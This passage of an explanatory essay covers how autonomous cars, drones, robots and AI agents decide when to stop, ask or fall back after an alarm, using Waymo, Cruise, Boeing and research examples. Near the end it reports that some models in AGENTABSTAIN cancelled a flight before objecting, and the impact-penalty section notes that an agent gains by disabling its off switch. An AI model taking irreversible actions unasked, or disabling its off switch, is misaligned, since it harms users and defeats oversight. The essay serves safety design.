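This is the same rule as C ÷ (C + L). In Chow's version, a rejection carries a penalty of 0.2 whether or not the answer would have been right. Rejecting a right answer therefore raises the total penalty by 0.2, and rejecting a wrong one lowers it by 0.8. With C = 0.2 and L = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2, so the system should reject its answer when the chance of an error is above 20%.

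*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only has to determine whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. This makes the rule more practical for agents. Suppose bad inputs are ten times rarer than the developer thought. An alarm then has a 0.9% chance of being real instead of 8.3%, but the agent should still carry on with the draft and stop before the payment. The mistake would change the decision for an action with a threshold of 5%.

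### What the rule assumes

The first assumption is that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 8% of the inputs to which a monitor gives an 8% chance of being bad really are bad. Many monitors produce scores that aren't probabilities. According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, Chow's rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are estimated from data, as they nearly always are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule doesn't give the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

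The survey recommends a method based on measured detection and false-alarm rates. A developer can run the monitor on labelled cases at several settings, calculate the average cost at each, as in the table above, and choose the setting with the lowest. This removes the need for calibrated scores, but the developer still has to know how common bad inputs are in real use, which can't be estimated from a test set in which half the cases are bad.

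The rule also requires knowing how much harm a mistake or a stop would do. The money lost to a wrong payment is easy to estimate, but the harm from a leaked medical record is not. The harm from a stop can also change from hour to hour, although according to the survey, researchers usually treat it as constant.

In the example, I assumed that stopping always prevents the harm, but the person who answers may be wrong. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. There was no crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigators, doesn't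 explain the wrong answer.

If reviewers catch only a share q of the faults, the threshold becomes C ÷ (C + qL). When reviewers miss half of the bad account numbers, the threshold for the payment doubles to 0.1%. The agent should still stop for the alarm, but stopping prevents only half as much harm.

### Operators who stop listening

A person who checks 12 alarms and finds one fault may not check the next 12 as carefully. Axelsson believed that a low share of real alarms would quickly "teach" a security officer to ignore them all, even if the alarms were few enough to investigate. He offered no measurements, but he noted old advice in security circles that the time to get past a burglar alarm is during the day, when false alarms have made the guards lax.

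Laboratory evidence suggests that people discount unreliable alarms without ignoring them completely. In experiments that James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton published in 1995, about nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, responding to roughly half the alarms if half were real. The cost rule doesn't support this strategy. When nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, it calls for responding to all of them or none, depending on the costs.

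Suppose a monitor catches 90 of every 100 bad inputs, but only 8.3% of its alarms are real. An operator who did the same with these alarms would respond to only seven or eight of the 90 bad inputs caught. The exact number means little, because it extrapolates from a laboratory task to a much lower reliability, but it shows why a detection rate measured without the operator can be misleading.

EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide to industrial alarm systems, rates an average of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes for one person as very likely to be acceptable in steady operation, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. One every ten minutes is 144 a day. At the error rates in the first example, agents would produce 144 alarms in about 13,000 steps, or some 260 runs of 50 steps. A company with thousands of runs a day would need more staff or far fewer false alarms.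 The comparison is rough, because a question from an agent may take longer to settle than an alarm in a control room.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for security staff: acting on every signal wastes effort when most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before responding. Waiting can work if more evidence will arrive and little harm will happen in the meantime, but it doesn't help if the agent is about to send the payment.

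### The San Francisco power outage

Averages like one alarm every ten minutes also hide the problem of many alarms arriving together from one cause. This happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and it waits until someone answers. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, many requests came at once, and the backlog left some cars standing at intersections.

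The explanation wasn't clear at first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) described cars that had stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and quoted experts who suspected that the outage had cut the cellular link to the remote staff. Waymo declined to tell Axios why the cars had been stuck for so long, and published its account of the backlog soon afterwards. In a later filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) gave more detail:

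- From about noon, signals were dark, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours.
- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to rise well above their usual number, and answers slowed down.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted under the regulator's rules as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says that not all of them were at dark signals and some were due to ordinary traffic. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure in the filing is for stops, and one car could stop several times.

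The harm was still considerable. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car manually. The telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes.

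A backlog like this can build up quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests an hour. At 80 requests an hour, most cars get a prompt answer. At 120, the queue grows by 20 an hour, so a car that asks after two hours has 40 requests ahead of it and waits about 24 minutes. Waymo hasn't published the actual rates. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), in February 2026 it had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That may be plenty if cars ask rarely and at different times.

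The backlog also made each stop more disruptive. On a normal day, a needless question takes a few seconds. During the outage, it could leave a car blocking an intersection for minutes. Suppose C is 1 and L is 999, so that the threshold is 0.1%. If the queue raises C to 100, the threshold rises to 9.1%, and an alarm with an 8.3% chance of being real is no longer worth stopping for. A car with a fixed threshold can't take this into account.

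In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith draws a related distinction between cars that keep moving safely or reach a safe resting state while they wait for help and cars that simply pause in traffic. Only the first kind can wait with little danger or disruption.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo made two changes that deal directly with the surge. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so staff can respond sooner. Staff can also tell the cars that a region has a blackout. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. The company also promised better emergency procedures and more training for the people who answer its emergency line.

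The regional marking probably works because it changes what the car should expect. On an ordinary evening, a dark signal is unusual, and the car may have misread it. During a blackout, dark signals are normal, and each one is further evidence of the outage. But many cars share the marking, so an error in it could mislead them all at once.

It isn't clear how well the changes work. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the city's Fourth of July celebrations that year, and that the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. A holiday crowd is a different problem from a power cut, so the gridlock doesn't show that the fix for dark signals failed.

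Outsiders can't calculate how large a surge the remote staff could handle. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would increase its capacity. Later that month, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that seven companies, including Waymo, had answered a US senator's questions about their remote staff. According to the senator, none disclosed how often those workers have to help a car.

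## Choosing the least committal action

Even when an alarm is worth acting on, doing nothing is often a good choice. If the agent was about to delete a folder, for example, the folder will still be there tomorrow. A falling lander can't wait. If it is 3.7 km above Mars and descending at 100 metres per second, it has 37 seconds before it hits the ground, and a radio signal to Earth takes several minutes to arrive. Schiaparelli's software used suspect data once a timer ran out because doing nothing would have meant crashing.

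Even a lander has some options that commit it less than others. It can't reattach its parachute after releasing it, but it may be able to delay the release for a few seconds while it recalculates its tilt. The least committal action therefore depends on which steps the agent can reverse and how long its present situation will stay safe.

### Six responses to one alarm

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete a project folder because there is a backup. The backup tool reports that the backup finished on Monday and that it contains a file created on Tuesday. Both can't be true. The agent has six responses short of deleting the folder, in rough order of how much of the task each one gives up:

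1. Read again. The agent repeats the same query, in case the fault was temporary.
2. Verify by another route. It tries to open the Tuesday file in the backup itself.
3. Continue with reduced authority. It does only what it can reverse, such as moving the folder to a recycle bin that keeps files for 30 days.
4. Hold. It leaves the folder alone and gets on with other work.
5. Ask. It describes the conflict to the user and waits for an answer.
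6. Stop in a controlled way. It ends the whole clean-up, leaves nothing half-finished and reports what it has and hasn't done.

In the table, a true alarm means the backup lacks the latest files, and a false alarm means the backup is complete and only a clock was wrong.

| Response | Alarm true | Alarm false |
|---|---|---|
| Delete as asked | Recent work lost for good | Job done |
| Read again | Same report, unless the fault was temporary | A few seconds lost |
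| Open the file in the backup | Agent finds that the file is missing | A minute lost, then job done |
| Move to the recycle bin | User can restore the folder | Disk space freed a month late |
| Hold | Nothing lost | Disk space not freed |
| Ask | User makes a new backup | A few minutes of the user's time |
| Stop the clean-up | Nothing lost | Other folders not cleaned up either |

Deleting the file is the only response that could do irreparable harm. Opening it is the best first step, because that does little harm in either column and will probably settle the question. If it doesn't, moving the file to the recycle bin accomplishes most of the task and still lets the user recover the file. By the cost threshold, a loss as large as permanent deletion could cause justifies some delay even when the alarm is probably false.

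A different deadline can change the best response. If the disk will be full in ten minutes and a hospital's records system will then stop saving data, holding off is no longer safe. Moving the folder to the recycle bin isn't safe either, because it frees no space. The agent could copy the folder to another disk and then delete the original, which takes more work but loses no data.

The deadline also limits how far down the list the agent can go. The agent can try a response only if enough time will remain afterwards for a safe fallback. A drone that has 60 seconds of battery left and needs 15 seconds to land has 45 seconds for everything else, so it can ask a person who answers in 20 seconds but not one who takes a minute.

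For a moving robot, stopping may have to come first. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a ladder of four fallbacks for when no available action passes the safety check:

1. Brake, using a manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance for every situation the robot should meet.
2. Back up to the last position from which it had a safe action.
3. Search for a new plan among more candidates.
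4. Ask a person to take over.

The order makes sense because a moving robot gets closer to a possible hazard while it thinks, whereas a folder doesn't change while an agent rereads a report. The proposal also requires developers to publish how often a robot uses each fallback, alongside its collision rate. Otherwise a robot could look safe just because it keeps stopping.

### Attainable utility preservation

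If developers could calculate how much an action commits an agent, they wouldn't have to rank every action by hand. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed one way to do this in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. Their method penalizes the agent for any action that changes how well it could pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing.

Let R(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in situation s. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, a) for each. This is how well it could achieve goal i if it took action a now and then did its best to pursue that goal. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent maximizes

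R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

For the folder, suppose there are three auxiliary goals: restoring a file for a colleague, freeing disk space and auditing the project. If the agent does nothing for a moment, it can still achieve each with a value of 10. If the backup is incomplete, the calculation might look like this:

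| Action | Task reward | Values of the other goals | Total change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Recycle bin | 4 | 9, 10, 9 | 2 | 4 − 2λ |
| Delete | 5 | 2, 10, 0 | 18 | 5 − 18λ |

With λ = 0.5, the recycle bin scores 3, doing nothing scores 0 and deleting scores −4. The agent would delete the folder only if λ were below 1/16, and would do nothing if λ were above 2. The method therefore gives a sensible answer over a wide range of λ, even though nobody told the agent that deletion is irreversible.

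The auxiliary goals don't have to match what people care about. Destroying things tends to make many goals harder to achieve, so even a random goal can reveal the damage. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried the method in SafeLife, a set of game worlds full of patterns that an agent can easily wreck. With only one randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects.

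But the calculation assumes that the agent knows its situation, and an implausible combination of inputs gives it reason to doubt that. If the backup is complete, neither deleting the folder nor moving it to the recycle bin changes much, so both penalties are close to zero. If there is an 8.3% chance that the backup is incomplete, the average penalty is about 1.5λ for deleting (0.083 × 18λ) and about 0.17λ for the recycle bin (0.083 × 2λ). With λ = 0.5, deleting scores about 4.3 and the bin about 3.9, so an agent that averaged over both possibilities would delete the folder. An agent that used each action's worst-case penalty would still choose the bin. Using the worst case fits the definition of a least committal action better, because the action has to be acceptable whichever input proves wrong.

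### Where the do-nothing baseline fails

The penalty measures change from what would happen if the agent did nothing, so it works badly when doing nothing is disastrous. Take a lander at the last moment when firing its thrusters can still save it. Its auxiliary goals are taking photographs and measuring the wind. If it does nothing, both values fall to 0, and if it fires, both are 10. The total change is 20. With a reward of 15 for a safe landing, firing scores

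15 − 20λ,

which is negative for any λ above 0.75. A cautious lander would let itself crash. One second earlier, the penalty would have been close to zero, because a step of doing nothing would still have left time to fire. The method thus works for the lander until the moment when the decision can't wait.

The same baseline can also leave harm unpenalized. If the lander is about to crash whatever it does, every auxiliary value is already zero, so wrecking its instruments adds no penalty.

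The penalty can also miss delayed harm. Suppose the agent schedules the folder for deletion at midnight. It could still cancel the deletion, so its ability to pursue other goals hardly changes and the penalty is small. At every later step it does nothing, which is the baseline, so there is no further penalty. The folder is then deleted at midnight without the agent ever receiving a penalty for the loss.

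One possible repair is to penalize only losses, which would stop the agent from letting the lander crash. Turner and colleagues also penalize gains, because an agent can achieve more once it disables its own off switch. Another possible repair is to replace "do nothing" with an action that engineers know to be safe in that setting, such as hovering for a drone or staying on the parachute for a lander. The agent then needs a list of safe actions and a way to keep them available. Some robot designs already work this way.

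### When ordinary objects mislead a car

Tesla drivers have reported that their cars reacted to unlit traffic lights that a truck was carrying to be installed, and to pictures of stop signs on billboards. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) call such implausible combinations of objects semantic anomalies. The truck and the traffic lights are both ordinary, and the car may identify both correctly, but working traffic lights don't travel down a road.

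Elhafsi and colleagues recreated these scenes in a driving simulator. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of phrases, such as a traffic light on a truck, and a language model reasoned about whether anything on the list could confuse the car. Every anomaly made the simulated car stop unnecessarily in an unsafe place, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway.

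The language model detected 92% of the 50 anomalies. Two conventional detectors, which look for unfamiliar images or uncertain classifications, caught 48% and 30%. However, the language model raised false alarms on 22% of ordinary observations, and on 46% of those in ordinary drives past traffic lights. At two observations a second, a 22% rate would mean a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds on average, so a car that braked for each one would be undrivable.

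Most of the errors came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. With correct descriptions, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%. When tested on spotting errors in the car's own object detection, it caught only 9% of them and raised false alarms on 42% of correct cases, while one of the conventional detectors caught 80% with a similar false-alarm rate. A monitor that reads only a description can't detect errors in it, so a car would need both kinds of monitor.

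### AESOP

Frequent false alarms are easier to tolerate if the response to them is mild. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) describe AESOP, a system built around this idea, in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. When a quick check raises the alarm, the robot moves so as to keep its options open while a slower language model determines whether there is any danger.

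The quick check compares the present scene with the robot's past experience. A small language model turns a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar descriptions close together. In its simplest form, the anomaly score is

score = −max over past scenes of (e · eᵢ) ÷ (|e| |eᵢ|),

where e is the embedding of the present scene and eᵢ that of a past one. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A scene that closely matches at least one earlier scene has a score near −1. In the main tests, the alarm went off when the score was higher than for 95% of ordinary scenes, so about one ordinary scene in 20 would trigger it.

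What the robot does next depends on plans it has already made. Take a drone on its way to deliver a package, with a car park and an open field as emergency landing sites:

1. Before any alarm, the drone flies towards its destination but moves only in ways that keep at least one emergency site within reach.
2. When the alarm goes off, it switches to a set of recovery plans, one for each site it can still reach. For the first K seconds, all of these plans require the same commands, and only then do they separate.
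3. While the drone flies this shared part, the language model considers the scene. It can choose one of the sites or decide that the anomaly is harmless.
4. The drone then lands at the chosen site or carries on to its destination.

K is the longest the language model may take to answer. In the simulations K was 1.5 seconds, and each plan had to get the drone to its site within 4 seconds, which left 2.5 seconds after the decision. The drone usually slows down after an alarm, even though nobody programmed it to, because a slower drone can reach more places.

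Sinha and colleagues prove that if the drone starts with at least one workable recovery plan, it will always have one. They also prove that it will reach, within a fixed time of the alarm, whichever site the language model chooses. The proof requires an accurate model of the drone's motion, an answer within K seconds and sites where the drone can remain safely. It covers only the sites that were within reach when the alarm went off, and there might be only one such site.

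### What AESOP's tests measured

In 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly, Sinha and colleagues compared AESOP with two other planners that used the same alarm and the same language model:

| Planner | Reached the chosen site |
|---|---|
| Looks for a recovery plan only after the language model has answered | 15% |
| Always keeps recovery plans, but flies on as normal until the answer comes | 23% |
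| AESOP | 100% |

The planner in the middle row had good options when the alarm went off, but the drone kept flying while it waited for an answer, and by the time the answer arrived the chosen site was often out of reach. At 2.5 metres per second, roughly its speed in one of the simulations, the drone travels almost 4 metres during a 1.5-second wait.

The 100% shows only that the drone could carry out the decision. Sinha and colleagues tested separately whether the decisions were right, using written descriptions of scenes that an air taxi might meet, some with dangerous anomalies and others with harmless ones. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones, so even a drone with a perfect planner would have flown on in about one in nine dangerous cases. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 called for a fallback in only 65%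 of the dangerous cases and 6% of the harmless ones.

Better reasoning also takes longer. On the team's hardware, the quick check took less than a tenth of a second, including object detection. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average to reason about a scene, and GPT-4 took 18.9, during which a drone at 2.5 metres per second would fly 47 metres. These models are old and newer ones may be faster, but developers still have to choose between speed and better reasoning. With K at 19 seconds, a drone would have to stay close to its landing sites or hover.

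The team also flew a real drone, which had to land on a red box. When another drone was already there, the test drone landed on a blue box instead, and when both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding area. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also set off the alarm, and the language model correctly let the landing continue. The test covered only a few scenarios, but they included a false alarm, which a system like this has to handle well, because a detector that simply made the drone abort would have prevented the landing.

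The quick check depends heavily on what counts as past experience. In a driving simulator, a version that worked directly from camera images raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary scenes when it had seen the same roads before, and on 57% when the roads were unfamiliar. A version that worked from written descriptions lowered the rate to 19% because it ignored much of the change in scenery. Sinha and colleagues left open what the robot should do if the language model doesn't answer in time. The designer needs to choose that default beforehand, such as having the drone hover or land at the nearest site.

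### Late answers

A correct answer can be useless by the time it arrives. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) tested this in simulated street navigation with a stand-in for a vision-language model, a model that takes images as well as text. The stand-in always picked the best route available when it was asked, but delivered its choice up to 5 seconds later. When the robot followed the delayed choice, its success rate fell sharply at delays above 2 seconds and was close to zero by 4. It succeeded more than 80% of the time, even with a 5-second delay, when it instead used the choice to adjust the scores of its own up-to-date routes.

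A simple controller can also keep a machine stable in the meantime. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026), a program with a few fixed modes flew a simulated drone while a vision-language model took 4 to 7 seconds to interpret the scene. Because the program handled the flying, success depended mainly on whether the model reasoned soundly, and a faster model that reasoned poorly did not help.

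### FORTRESS and later systems

AESOP's designers chose its landing sites, which works for a drone over a known field but not for one that flies across an unfamiliar city. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a system called FORTRESS, which does its slow reasoning before anything goes wrong.

During normal operation, a vision-language model marks places in the camera image that fit a general description, such as an empty flat roof. Another model lists about ten kinds of danger to expect, such as high temperature or people nearby. The robot stores both. When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot looks for a path to one of the stored places, checking what is near each point of the path against the list of dangers. If every path to that place is unsafe, it tries the next place.

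On the FORTRESS team's drone, finding places to land took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model, but both happened before any alarm. After an alarm, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and the route planner took 1.28 seconds. AESOP's drone can react sooner because it has a complete plan ready when the alarm goes off. FORTRESS takes about a second longer but can avoid hazards that nobody had located when the drone took off.

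The check also covers implausible or dangerous combinations of ordinary things. A walking robot at a construction site can safely pass a ladder or a person, but a person on a ladder could get hurt. On data from that robot, FORTRESS had a balanced accuracy of 90% (the average of the share of unsafe scenes it caught and the share of safe scenes it cleared). The best of three reasoning models that judged each scene on the spot reached 87%. On made-up scenes for boats, the figures were 97% and 83%.

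Those FORTRESS results use the best embedding model for each task. The model that reached 90% on the walking robot had the lowest scores on boats and cars, and the other two reached only 73% and 66% on the robot. A developer who picked a model from the boat results would have lost the advantage on the robot. FORTRESS also assumes that refuges stay in place and that each danger has a fixed radius, which suits a roof better than a gap in moving traffic.

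Predicting dangers in advance doesn't show which one caused a particular problem. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) asked a model to name possible hazards every four seconds. Over 40 seconds it listed 30 to 40, and since only one had caused the robot's trouble, fewer than 5% were correct. When the researchers asked only after something had disturbed the robot, one model's answers were correct 83% of the time. A long list is less of a problem for FORTRESS, because a danger that never appears only rules out a few routes. Waiting for a disturbance gives a better diagnosis, but it only works if the robot survives the disturbance.

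Autonomous ships need a fallback that lasts until a person can take over. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) designed one to fit a draft code from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The draft code requires a ship outside its normal operating conditions to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator. The operator must be able to take control at once, and the ship can't change its voyage plan without approval.

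One system for autonomous vessels draws a few short routes over open water on the camera image, and a vision-language model picks one or tells the vessel to stay where it is. The system can steer away from a burning boat, or from a flag that means divers are below, but it can't decide to sail to another port. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered within 10 seconds understood the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. Ten seconds is fast enough to be useful, because experiments on inland vessels suggest that a person needs more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simple situations.

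More recent robot monitors combine an alarm with a recovery step. In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a real robot that packed reels failed in 18 of 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of the failures, and the robot recovered from 13 using predefined steps, with no false triggers. The test was small, but it measured how often the robot recovered, which many studies of alarms leave out. *ReAP* (2026) adds a prediction of where a proposed action will lead, because from the same position one action may bring recovery and another may make things worse. This prediction is closer to what a robot needs when it chooses a fallback, since the fallback is also an action and may be the more dangerous choice.

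### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS that moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack gets too high. The original version used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so a false high reading could activate it repeatedly. This contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

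The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approved a redesign in November 2020. According to its published review, the flight-control software now compares both sensors. If they differ by more than a threshold (5.5 degrees with the flaps up, according to Boeing), the software alerts the crew and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight, even if the readings later agree. It doesn't determine which sensor is right. Keeping MCAS off avoids the mistake on Qantas Flight 72, where the software went back to a faulty sensor after 1.2 seconds.

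Switching MCAS off is the least committal action here because the aircraft doesn't need it to stay in the air. MCAS changes how the controls feel at high angles of attack, and the FAA found that a crew can fly and land safely without it. If the alarm is correct, the crew avoids a false nose-down command. If both readings are in fact close enough for safe use, the crew loses some assistance it would rarely need.

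Boeing also reduced what MCAS can do when the sensors agree. It now acts only once for each high-angle event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. This limits the harm if both sensors are wrong in the same way, which comparing them wouldn't reveal.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

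Cruise's lawyers published an investigation in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. It found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a minor side impact. One of its side cameras still showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs, but the software didn't use this to correct the mistake.

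What ended the pullover was a plausibility check. The pedestrian's body obstructed the left rear wheel, which turned at a different speed from the others. The software took this for a failed wheel-speed sensor and made an immediate stop. It had the wrong explanation for the conflict, but the response was right under either explanation. The decision to pull over was right under only one:

| Response after the first stop | A person is under the car | Nobody is under the car |
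|---|---|---|
| Stay put | No further injury from the car | Car blocks a lane |
| Pull over | Car drags the person | Lane is clear |

Cruise could have let its cars pull over only when the software had good evidence that nobody was underneath, and otherwise kept them in place until a person had checked. Blocking a lane has risks, including a second collision, and Waymo's stalled cars showed how much trouble many stationary vehicles can cause, but people can move a stationary car a few minutes later.

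In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that, after some collisions, a car might try to pull over when it should stay where it was. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Much like the software on Flight 72, the fallback would therefore have looked fine in nearly all ordinary use.

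The Boeing and Cruise systems both had a default response for when something went wrong. Boeing's disables a function and leaves the rest to a trained crew. Cruise's started a new movement, which was safe only if the car had classified the collision correctly. A fallback that depends on the inputs in doubt is a poor choice.

### What developers tell their models

Language-model agents rarely have a fallback planner like AESOP's. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that robots often hand control to a simpler, well-understood controller when conditions fall outside the range engineers have checked. Systems built on large general-purpose models typically have neither a defined range nor a verified controller. Their developers rely partly on written guidance.

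The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It says Claude should look for ways to avoid this, such as asking someone a question while continuing to work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It calls for more caution before a potentially destructive action, because that is usually when a pause for confirmation is most worth the delay. This is close to the order of responses for the folder, where the agent carries on if a mistake would be easy to reverse and asks before taking a step that would be hard to reverse.

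The constitution also covers agents that run into obstacles, such as a failed test or a refused permission. Claude should be especially careful about concluding that a situation isn't real or that a safeguard doesn't apply, and should consider what would be at stake if the situation were real. An agent that followed this advice would ask about an impossible location log even if it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic also accepts a report that a task can't be done as specified. Like the flag in the coding experiments, such a report gives Claude an alternative to forcing a result.

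OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. An impossible combination of inputs often creates such a situation, because a user who asks for heart-rate peaks is unlikely to say what to do if the location log is wrong. In an earlier explanation of the Spec, OpenAI wrote that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

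A model guided by values has to decide for itself when a side effect is serious enough for a pause. Examples could help, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Pausing is a difficult choice when both waiting and acting could do harm, and an example about deleting a folder wouldn't help much with that.

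Written guidance also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, models from several developers cancelled a flight first and objected to the contradictory request afterwards. A program between the agent and its tools can enforce a pause more reliably by holding any irreversible call until a second check or a person has approved it. OpenAI does something similar for dots, its always-on agents. According to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can set rules for what a dot may do, and a separate check takes place before it acts. Such a check can stop a payment or a deletion, but the developer still has to decide what the agent should do while it waits, a decision that may matter more than the check for a robot that is already moving.
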